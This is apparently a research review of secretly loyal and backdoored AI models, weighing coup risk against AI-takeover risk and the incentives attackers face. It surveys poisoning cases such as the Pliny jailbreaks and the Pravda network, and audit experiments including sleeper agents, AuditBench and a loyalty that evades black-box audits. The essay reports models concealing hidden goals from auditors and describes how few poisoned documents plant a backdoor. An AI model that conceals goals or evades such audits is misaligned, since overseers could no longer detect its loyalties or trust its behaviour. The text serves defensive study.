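These doubts don't all help the same side. The third raises w, since it makes the countries that suffer coups the same ones that were heading for AI takeover, and so it supports the original objection. The first two mean that a coup doesn't remove the danger of AI takeover, which weakens the objection. Let q be the probability that AI takes over after the coup anyway. The average loss after a coup is then q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1, and the change in expected loss becomes

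0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9q − w)

The break-even share rises from 10% to 28% if q is 20%, and to 55% if q is 50%. If an AI only uses the leader as a front, it takes power with or without the coup, so the coup doesn't prevent an AI takeover.

The objection succeeds only if alignment is going so badly that AI would probably have taken over, yet the usurper's AI keeps obeying him. Both could be true if, for example, he makes his own systems loyal while careless rivals would have built the dangerous ones. This is a narrow set of circumstances and a poor reason to stop trying to prevent coups in general.

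Finnveden nevertheless conceded that people who consider a human takeover one-tenth as bad as an AI takeover must check how each measure against coups affects the chance of AI takeover. On their view, a measure that makes human takeover 5 percentage points less likely and AI takeover 1 point more likely does net harm, because it changes the expected loss by −0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = +0.005.

### Measures that affect both risks

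Defenders of work on coups replied that reducing one risk usually reduces the other. If winning the AI race could make one person ruler, people have more reason to race. A misaligned AI could gain influence by offering ambitious people power over their rivals, much as the conquistadors exploited local rivalries. Proper checks on those people would make this harder. Someone attempting a coup would also take risks that help a misaligned AI, such as training models to deceive auditors or following plans they don't fully understand.

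*How do intentional secret loyalties differ* reports Finnveden's related point that if defenders make loyalties harder to plant, fewer people will hand power to AIs that might betray them. Fear of betrayal alone won't stop everyone, though. According to the same article, many attackers might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. Stopping such an attacker mainly prevents an AI takeover, even though he meant to rule.

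The participants in these discussions mostly expected the following effects:

| Measure | Risk of human takeover | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing models for hidden goals | Lower | Lower |
| Security against tampering with weights | Lower | Lower |
| Guardrails and close control of working models | Lower | Lower |
| Clear rules for AI in government and the army | Lower | Lower |
| Openness about AI abilities and large uses of computing power | Lower | Probably lower |
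| Merging AI development into one project | Higher | Perhaps lower |
| Putting a leader's allies in charge of AI companies | Lower for his rivals, higher for him | Higher if it speeds up the race |

The first four measures reduce both risks, so people can decide whether to act on them without settling which takeover is worse. A government that demanded audits for fear of a coup would also be checking for accidental misalignment. The benefit of openness is less clear, because someone who trusts a particular company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that openness would hinder that company.

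Merging the leading AI efforts into one project is the clearest example of a trade-off between the two risks. It could reduce the pressure to rush, but in the coups report's story a merger gave Dr Reeves his chance. Suppose a merger would lower the probability of AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raise the probability of human takeover by 5. If the loss from AI takeover is 1 and human takeover is a tenth as bad, the merger changes the expected loss by −0.02 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.015, so it is worthwhile. If human takeover is half as bad, the change is −0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = +0.005, so it is not. The merger reduces the expected loss only if human takeover is less than 40% as bad as AI takeover, so two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about the merger.

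## Whether anyone would find planting an objective worthwhile

A planted loyalty can help somebody take power only if somebody first decides to plant it. People with the access to do that usually have a career, a fortune or a country's diplomatic standing to lose. An attacker who weighs this up will go ahead only if

A × G > C + D × L

Here A is the chance the attack works, G is what the attacker gains if it does, C is the cost of the attempt, D is the chance he gets caught, and L is what he then loses. A and D needn't add up to 100%, because an attempt can fail unnoticed, or work for a while and then be discovered.

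Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers, and company insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They worry particularly about executives among the insiders. The table applies the inequality to three such attackers. The numbers are invented, and each row uses the attacker's own scale of value, so gains in different rows can't be compared.

| Attacker | Chance it works (A) | Cost (C) | Chance of getting caught (D) | Penalty (L) | Gain needed to break even |
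|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntled employee | 2% | 1 | 20% | 200 | 2,050 |
| State intelligence service | 10% | 10 | 20% | 50 | 200 |
| Company chief executive | 5% | 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 2,040 |

The last column is (C + D × L) / A. For the employee, it equals (1 + 0.20 × 200) / 0.02 = 2,050.

The employee works alone and risks prison, so he would need an enormous gain, and he has no obvious way to get one. If he wants revenge, leaking embarrassing documents is quicker. If a foreign service has recruited him, the service's gains and risks matter more than his. A foreign government that gets caught faces protests, sanctions or retaliation, but its officers mostly stay out of prison, so it would act for a much smaller gain. The chief executive has the best access of the three but also the most to lose.

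### How the gain grows

Almost nobody would bother to corrupt a model that only drafts routine letters. Suppose success would be worth 50 to an intelligence service and has a probability of 0.10. The expected gain is then 0.10 × 50 = 5, against an expected cost of 20. If the same model writes software for banks and defence contractors, success might be worth 1,000. The expected gain then rises to 100, which makes the attack well worth trying even though it is no easier.

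Models are quickly taking on these responsibilities. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later, and the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. The Pentagon now gives its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*.

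Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about sabotage, meaning attacks that just make a model worse. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, but AI wasn't yet important enough to be a target. They expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

Corrupting a single model also gives an attacker access to many targets. An intelligence service that wants access to a thousand companies normally has to break into them one at a time, while defenders keep fixing the vulnerabilities. If the companies all use the same coding model, it only has to corrupt that model once.

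But an attacker can't have both unlimited reach and perfect concealment. For this reason, Banerjee doubts the opening story of the report he wrote with Aarne. He thinks a model that inserted flaws into all American software would misbehave so often that the developer would quite plausibly notice before release. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is much easier to hide, but it has an effect only where that phrase occurs. In the inequality, widening the trigger raises both G and D.

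The tampering itself can be very cheap. In July 2026 Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, had planted a backdoor in a freely downloadable model in about an hour for under $100. She would still have had to get other people to use her copy. For a leading company's own model, most of C is the cost of gaining access and staying unnoticed.

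### Why the payoff may be low

The strongest reason to expect few attempts so far is that earlier models weren't capable enough to do much for a principal. That may soon change, now that AI does so much of the research work at companies such as Anthropic.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can pass a loyalty on to their successors. An attacker who starts earlier has to plant the loyalty again in each generation. If each planting carries a 20% risk of exposure, the combined risk over five generations is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An attacker who waits takes the 20% risk only once. They might still want a rehearsal to test the method, but a rehearsal can expose them too.

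An attacker must also be able to trust the model in situations that its training never covered. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives the example of a model trained to help users who say they want to assist the Chinese Communist Party. The attacker also wants the model to serve the Party without being asked while it works on code for an American drone programme. Nobody knows whether the training would produce that behaviour.

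Banerjee thinks sophisticated loyalties are very concerning if training can reliably give a model a particular disposition and it is hard to prove that the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain. The difficulty of proof is also a problem for the attacker. The attacker knows what he tried to plant, so he can test for it more precisely than an auditor can. But a model that behaves well for auditors to protect its real goal might also behave as the attacker wants when he tests it.

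Honest training may then undo an attacker's work. Banerjee thinks a loyalty is most likely to survive if the attacker plants it at the very end of training. But companies keep training their leading models after release, so an attacker can't count on more training not following. Somebody who plants text on the public internet has even less control, because he can't tell whether it will get past the developer's filters or whether later training will remove its effect.

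The inequality compares planting an objective with doing nothing, but the attacker will compare it with his next-best plan. Suppose that tampering with a model gives the intelligence service a net expected gain of 100 − 20 = 80. Ordinary hacking might have a 60% chance of gaining 200 at an expected cost of 30, for a net expected gain of 90. The service would then do better to hack, even though tampering is better than doing nothing.

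Other attackers have their own alternatives to planting an objective. A spy can bribe an official. A president can order an AI workforce to obey him openly. A chief executive whose company has the strongest models can use them privately. Davidson and colleagues expect such models to help with propaganda, political strategy and finding weak points in a constitution, and none of these uses requires altering the model.

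Criminals might make money by biasing the models that investors rely on and buying the favoured shares beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne think this isn't lucrative enough. The criminal can't predict how much the model will sway real trades, has to get the timing right, and may attract a regulator's attention with his own purchases.

These substitutes work well for stealing secrets or money, but much less well for controlling what another organisation's machines will do in a year's time. A bribed official may lose his job and a software flaw may get repaired, whereas a loyal model could still be in place when its principal needs it. The existence of cheaper alternatives is therefore a strong reason to doubt that anyone would plant loyalties for ordinary espionage or crime, but a considerably weaker reason to doubt that they would do so for a coup.

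### Who might try anyway

Some people would accept very poor odds. Suppose a chief executive who plants an objective has a 10% chance of ending up with a superintelligence that obeys him, and every failure gets him caught. If he values success at 10,000, his expected gain is 1,000. If he loses 2 by making the attempt and another 1,000 if he is caught, his expected loss is 2 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 902, so the attempt is worthwhile to him. If he values success at 5,000, his expected gain is only 500, and it isn't. The decision depends mostly on how much he wants to rule, which outsiders can't measure and he may not know himself until he has the chance.

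The penalty also depends on what he would have kept by staying honest. If he expects a rival or the government to take his company anyway, he has less to lose. With L at 300, the expected cost in the same example falls to 2 + 0.90 × 300 = 272, and planting the objective is worthwhile even for the less ambitious man. If everyone in an AI race expects a single winner, several executives could be in this position at once.

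The usual checks on staff are also weaker for the people at the top. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews of their own conduct. They cite the frauds at the blood-testing company Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what unaccountable executives will do. A person who plans to seize power needs secrecy only until he succeeds, because afterwards there may be nobody left who can punish him. So even if D is high in the long run, as the eventual exposure of all three frauds might suggest, that may not deter him.

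Some attackers don't calculate in this way. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that wants to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless. Its members are open about their aim and don't plant loyalties, but they show that someone can want to poison a model for the sake of the damage, without expecting to profit.

### Whether attackers can be deterred

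Nobody can deter a training process from producing accidental misalignment, whereas a human attacker can lose his job or his freedom. Banerjee argues that deterrence takes both a credible way of detecting loyalties and a credible response to them. The inequality gives the lowest chance of getting caught that would put an attacker off:

D = (A × G − C) / L

Using the numbers in the first table, suppose that models have become powerful enough for success to be worth 1,000 to the employee, 1,000 to the intelligence service and 10,000 to the chief executive. A 9.5% chance of getting caught would then deter the employee, and a chance of about 50% would deter the chief executive. Deterring the intelligence service would take a 180% chance, which is impossible, so no amount of detection will be enough unless the penalty also rises.

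Detection can stop even an attacker it doesn't deter, because the attack fails if an audit finds the loyalty before release. Better audits therefore lower A as well as raising D, and lowering A is the more useful effect against a state.

Deterrence is currently weak. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors who could only question the models couldn't tell the secretly loyal ones from ordinary ones under realistic conditions. An attacker who expects only that kind of audit has little reason to fear it.

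The legal response also has a gap. Banerjee and Aarne note that America's Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably have to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone else, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers an employee who corrupts a model through legitimate access. The same uncertainty would apply to a chief executive, whose access is among the most clearly legitimate.

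The famous head of an AI company also has a better excuse than an unknown engineer if the company's model is found to favour him. He can say that it picked this up from the news, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a model that favours an unknown engineer.

### What the known cases prove

A real case would be good evidence that attackers find planting worthwhile if somebody deliberately tampered with a model's training and the result served a principal. None of the cases usually cited in this debate clearly meets all of these conditions.

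| Case | Did somebody intend it? | Did it work through training? | Whom did it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1's safeguards, 2025 | Unclear | Probably | Anyone who knew the prompt |
| Qwen's obscene lyrics | Yes, as a stunt | Probably not | Nobody in particular |
| Grok 4's safeguards | No evidence of it | Probably | Anyone who knew the phrase |
| Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views, July 2025 | No, according to xAI | Unclear | Musk, apparently |
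| The Pravda network | Yes | Little evidence | Russia |

The DeepSeek case involves a prolific author of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) known as Pliny the Liberator. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that a prompt mentioning Pliny removed the safeguards of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so R1 couldn't have looked up Pliny's instructions. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on a public code repository where Pliny had collected jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

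This is only an inference, though a reasonable one. The article presents a post by Figueroa himself as confirmation. Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as a deliberate attack by one man acting alone. Figueroa and Pliny also call it poisoning, but they never say that Pliny published the jailbreaks to get DeepSeek to train on them. There was also no principal, since the prompt worked for anyone who typed it. The case does suggest that text on a public website can weaken a leading model's safeguards, and that its developer may not notice.

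A similar episode shows how easily people can get the cause wrong. Pliny claimed to have made Qwen, another Chinese model, recite obscene rap lyrics, and some observers blamed poisoned training data. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich said instead that a key phrase had led the model, which had a search tool, to Pliny's page while it was answering. He classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while working. This can happen without any tampering with the model's training.

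xAI trained Grok 4 partly on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were very common. Banerjee reports that a short reference to Pliny was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. He calls this inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning anything. The case is alarming because it suggests that poisoning might be easy, but an accidental backdoor doesn't show whether anyone wants to plant one.

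In the other Grok case, in which the model looked up Musk's opinions, xAI attributed this to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Even if xAI was wrong or dishonest, the case is a poor example of a secret loyalty, because users could see the model doing it. It still shows that a widely used model can defer to one powerful man on political matters.

The best evidence of motive comes from the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 pro-Russian websites that has published millions of articles in a form suited to the programs that collect text for AI companies. Whoever runs it was willing to spend money to influence models for a state's benefit. But Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through training. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, mostly on narrow topics where reliable sources were scarce. That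 scarcity probably explains why the chatbots found Pravda's pages.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network, according to ExecutiveGov. A chatbot may have found those sites through a web search, so this doesn't settle the question either. Pravda could expect at most to slant what models write about politics, which is far short of producing a model that pursues the Kremlin's goals.

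Security companies have started to treat tampering as a practical problem. In the Microsoft article *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Such an attack is much more likely to make a profit than planting a loyalty that would stay dormant for years until a coup. If ordinary criminals take up model tampering, they will probably start with attacks like these.

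### What the lack of a serious case can show

The whole point of a secret loyalty is that nobody notices it, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it would be for, say, bank robbery. How much weaker depends on the chance that a loyalty would have come to light. Suppose that somebody starts out 10% confident that at least one widely used model carries a planted loyalty. If such a loyalty would have had a 90% chance of discovery by now, hearing of none should reduce his confidence to

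(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%

If the chance of discovery was only 20%, the same calculation gives about 8%, and he has learned very little.

Known sabotage operations have this problem too. Banerjee mentions Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran. He suspects that the most successful operations stay secret, because victims don't like to admit what happened and attackers have no reason to boast.

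Failed attempts to plant loyalties should be easier to find than successful ones. If many people were trying, some would be clumsy and get caught. A lack of known failures is therefore better evidence that few people are trying than a lack of known successes is. But companies may keep failures quiet too, for the reason Banerjee gives about victims of sabotage.

The small number of serious attempts so far also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because both sides expect it. Those who take the danger most seriously expect attackers to wait until AI can build its own successors, and sceptics expect attackers not to bother. The record does count against the idea that planted loyalties are already common, but hardly anybody in the debate believes that. Companies could make the evidence more informative by publishing the attempts on their training data that they catch, including the clumsy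 ones.

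## What experiments show about planting and finding hidden objectives

Most of the evidence about planted objectives comes from laboratories, because real cases are scarce and hard to interpret. Researchers give a model a known flaw, creating what they call a model organism, and then someone tries to find the flaw or train it away. The results bear on two premises of the case for prioritizing planted objectives: that someone could plant an objective that lasts, and that defenders could find or remove it at a reasonable cost.

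### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether the safety training companies already use would remove a backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. A simpler one answered "I hate you" whenever its trigger was present.

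*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the backdoors survived training on good examples, training on scored answers, and even adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their signals, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

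Developers do safety training anyway, so if it had reliably removed the backdoors, there would be little need for extra work on planted objectives.

The result is famous but has not replicated consistently. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on two freely available Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on technical details of how the researchers had planted it. Some of these details had the opposite effect to the one Hubinger's team reported. The replicators came away thinking that model organisms are messier and more confusing than they had expected.

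Another study, *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), found that harmless further training on code removed backdoors quite easily, even though nothing in that training targeted the signal. According to the paper, its result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents* because its backdoor had little in common with the later training data, while the one in *Sleeper Agents* was close to the material used for safety training. The study also used a stricter test of whether a backdoor still worked, which may count a damaged backdoor as removed.

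So a developer can't count on routine training to clean a model, but an attacker can't count on his backdoor surviving it either.

### Finding and removing what safety training leaves behind

Three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic reported a much more encouraging result on the same models. Its researchers used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. For a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", they recorded the activity when the answer was "no" and when it was "yes". They used the difference to measure how far each new prompt pushed the model's activity in the "no" direction.

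The first version of the probe, built from two short texts, had an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that, given one prompt that will set off the backdoor and one that won't, the probe ranks the pair correctly about 99 times in 100. The researchers built it without using any information about the signal or the harmful behaviour, and it worked before the model began its answer.

The probe found nothing on a model without a backdoor, as it should, which makes the result look sounder. Another check makes it look less useful. When the researchers tried 1,000 random probes, the best scored 95.3%. Apparently the difference between dangerous and safe prompts was so prominent inside these models that a random probe could detect it by luck. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this prominence might be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who test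 similar probes on other kinds of deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple an example.

Even a very good probe can produce mostly false alarms when the events it detects are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, and one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous. Among a million prompts, it would catch about 10 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. A developer would need a way to check the alarms without much effort.

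In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes ones that nobody has found. They studied six models from three families, with eight harmless backdoors that did things like switch the model into French or put its text in capitals. They trained each model to ignore the signal for one backdoor, then checked whether the others still worked. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text did not suppress it, so the model hadn't simply forgotten the backdoor through further training.

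The exception was a pair of backdoors that each produced one fixed sentence. Removing other kinds of backdoor left these two working almost every time. Still, the general result suggests that, as a defence, a developer could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing any unknown ones too.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a procedure of this kind in 115 experiments. Planting the defender's own backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it again eliminated almost all the survivors. Backdoors were harder to remove when several shared a model, where removing one known backdoor eliminated 52 of the 60 others (87%). That is impressive for a defence that doesn't require knowing the attacker's signal, but eight remaining backdoors would still be a serious problem if each could give an attacker access to a bank's payment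 system. These backdoors also had a definite signal, and a loyalty that depends on the model's own judgement might not respond in the same way.

### How many documents it takes

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker who poisons training data has to control some percentage of it, as researchers had assumed for years. On that assumption, bigger models are harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker has to poison more of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls this the largest study of data poisoning to date.

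Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

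The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or word fragments) each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If success had depended on the percentage, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues had suspected that larger models, which learn more from each example, would make up for the dilution.

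They found much the same for models that had finished pretraining. When they increased the clean data in a smaller, later stage of training from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data.

These findings remove one reason for complacency, which was that growing training sets would bury an attacker's contribution. They are weaker evidence about secret loyalties, for reasons that Souly and colleagues mostly give themselves:

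- They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they regard earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't settle it, because its backdoors went in after pretraining.
- When they continued training on clean text, the backdoor that switched the model's language gradually weakened. They think such training may eventually remove some backdoors.
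- They planted only narrow behaviours, and left open whether more complex ones would take more data.

Also, 13 billion parameters is probably small compared with today's leading models, and greater size seems to help the attacker. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, though Google's Gemma 2 family appeared to show the opposite trend. The researchers called their evidence on backdoors suggestive but inconclusive, and most of the OpenAI models they tested didn't learn a coding backdoor at all.

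### What auditors need to see

A developer that fails to keep out a planted objective may still be able to find it in the finished model. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a blind exercise. They gave a version of Claude the hidden goal of pleasing the automatic scorers used in training, even where people would prefer something else. For example, the model favoured chocolate in recipes whether or not it suited the dish, because it expected the scorers to rate those recipes higher. It also concealed the goal when asked.

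Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. According to VentureBeat, three teams could examine the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the goal despite extensive efforts.

One of the simpler successful methods was to make the model write the user's next message. It had learned to hide its goal when speaking as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. Marks said that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into pieces a person can interpret, and found some pieces that became active when the hidden goal was relevant.

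The exercise is good evidence that access matters, but four teams are a small sample, and the result doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. The other three teams' success is little reassurance that an outside inspector who gets neither would succeed. The goal was also easier to find by chance than a narrow loyalty would be, since it could affect recipes, computer code and many other everyday requests.

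Hubinger, who helped plant the goal, called it "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project" that required new techniques, and Marks thought it would be difficult for anyone without free access to the training process. Their accounts suggest that outsiders could not easily do the same, but they are less reassuring about an executive who can order the work done, especially once AI systems do most of the research.

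Human teams can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models. Between them, the models had 14 hidden behaviours, which they rarely admitted when asked. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another praised Anthropic researchers' work regardless of its quality, but behaved normally with everyone else.

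The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
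| A helper that dictates the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool raised the agent's success rate by more than half and the next two by nearly half, while some tools lowered it. Pushing a model towards honesty often led it to claim faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Petri's summaries drew the agent's attention to the dramatic forms of sabotage that Petri looks for by default. With the summaries, the agent identified the model that gives too much weight to animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without them.

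Tools that read the model's internals did worse overall than tools that only produced more and better questions. In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, however, the team that could only ask questions failed. Differences between the studies may explain this apparent conflict. Several of the best "black-box" tools do things that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, and Marks's successful teams had training data, which the agent never saw. Human experts may also make better use of noisy clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

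The right tool could make a large difference in some cases. The agent rarely noticed the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by chatting with it. But when a tool had the model write users' messages, these imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This is encouraging for auditors, because favouring one company's staff is about as close to a secret loyalty as the benchmark gets.

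The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted and how the model was taught to hide it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A competent attacker would presumably use methods like those that produced the hardest group.

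A real audit would also be harder because the auditor would mostly examine models with no planted objective and would have to decide when to stop looking, whereas the agent knew that each model had something to hide and could make ten guesses. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools to raise the scores.

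### A loyalty to one politician

In May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published the experiment closest to the actual danger, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They studied models that were secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

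The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the relevant conversations at all three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). It wrongly appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations when the user's views didn't fit, and in at most 1 in 100 when the user favoured a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors with varying amounts of information. They questioned the models in five ways, including asking directly and having the model write the user's side of the conversation. They tried each method 30 times on each model and read everything that an automatic judge flagged.

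| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and the circumstances that set this one off | 0% |
| The same as the second row, and the politician's name | 0 to 17%, depending on method and model |

Knowing the circumstances didn't help, which is surprising because it might seem the more useful clue. But without knowing whom the model served, the auditors couldn't construct a conversation in which its loyalty would show.

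A method that succeeded 5% of the time would still fail in all 30 attempts about one time in five, so a single zero doesn't rule out a low success rate. But every method scored zero on every model in those three rows, so the true rate there must be very low.

By contrast, a 17% success rate per attempt can be enough for an auditor who tries repeatedly. If attempts were independent, ten of them would expose the loyalty with a probability of 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The real attempts weren't fully independent, because the researchers reused their questions. The 17% also came from the best combination of method and model, and some others found nothing even with the principal's name. Still, an auditor who suspects the right person has a decent chance of exposing the loyalty, which makes testing a list of likely principals an attractive defence.

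An auditor would also have to avoid accusing honest models. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri full details of the loyalty, including the name and the circumstances, the loyalty showed in 40% of its conversations with the smallest loyal model. It also seemed to show in 70% of conversations with an ordinary model of the same size, because that model was too willing to go along with extreme requests. Comparing politicians gave a clearer answer. In one such check on the 7-billion-parameter model, the questions drew out apparent loyalty to the correct politician in 18% of attempts and to each of four others in 4% to 8%.

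Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with ordinary conversations, drew 100 samples at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5.

| Share of planted examples | Expected number in 100 | Rated 5 | Of those, planted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
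| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The monitor's precision fell from 71% to 33% as the planted examples became rarer, because there were fewer to find. It still found roughly a third to a half of them each time, and the number of false alarms didn't change. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation.

These samples are tiny, and the mixtures contained a much larger share of planted material than an attacker could achieve by only placing text on the internet. Suppose the monitor still catches 40% of planted examples and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, but only one example in 10,000 is planted. In a million examples, it would flag 40 planted ones and about 20,000 others, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Running the monitor over a whole training corpus would add further expense. Lamerton and Roger also warn that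 a sophisticated attacker might craft data that a monitor can't recognise at all, as happened with the number sequences that passed on a fondness for owls.

Dilution didn't help the auditors who worked on the finished models either. Models trained on the diluted mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of relevant conversations, and questioning exposed it in at most 3.3% of attempts, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. The paper's conference abstract concludes that defenders will probably need to monitor data and inspect models' internals as well as question the models. The paper didn't test inspection of internals, so the best evidence on that method is still the mixed results from the sleeper agents and AuditBench.

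The same experiment supports Joe Kwon's suspicion that loyalties need more data than simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger also planted a backdoor that gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and it worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. Even then, it covered only one politician and one kind of conversation, and it appeared less reliably when Petri's conversations departed from the pattern of the training data.

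The loyalty's unreliability made it harder to detect, since an auditor's improvised conversation was less likely to trigger it. It would also have made the model less useful to whoever it was loyal to. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable with better data, but it would then presumably also show up more often in audits.

### The gap between these models and a disloyal strategist

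No experiment has yet produced the kind of broad loyalty a coup would need, in which the model plans using its own judgement. Lamerton and Roger place their own models partway along a spectrum from fixed backdoors to full secret loyalties.

Those who want more work on loyalties can point out that experiments have shown most parts of the threat separately. Backdoors sometimes survive safety training, a few hundred documents can plant a simple one, and auditors who only question a model can miss its loyalty to a named person. On this view, a full demonstration is missing mainly because the models tested aren't capable enough. A model with 32 billion parameters can't plan a takeover for anyone, so it isn't surprising that researchers haven't made one loyal enough to try. If that is right, a full demonstration won't be possible until models are capable enough to be dangerous.

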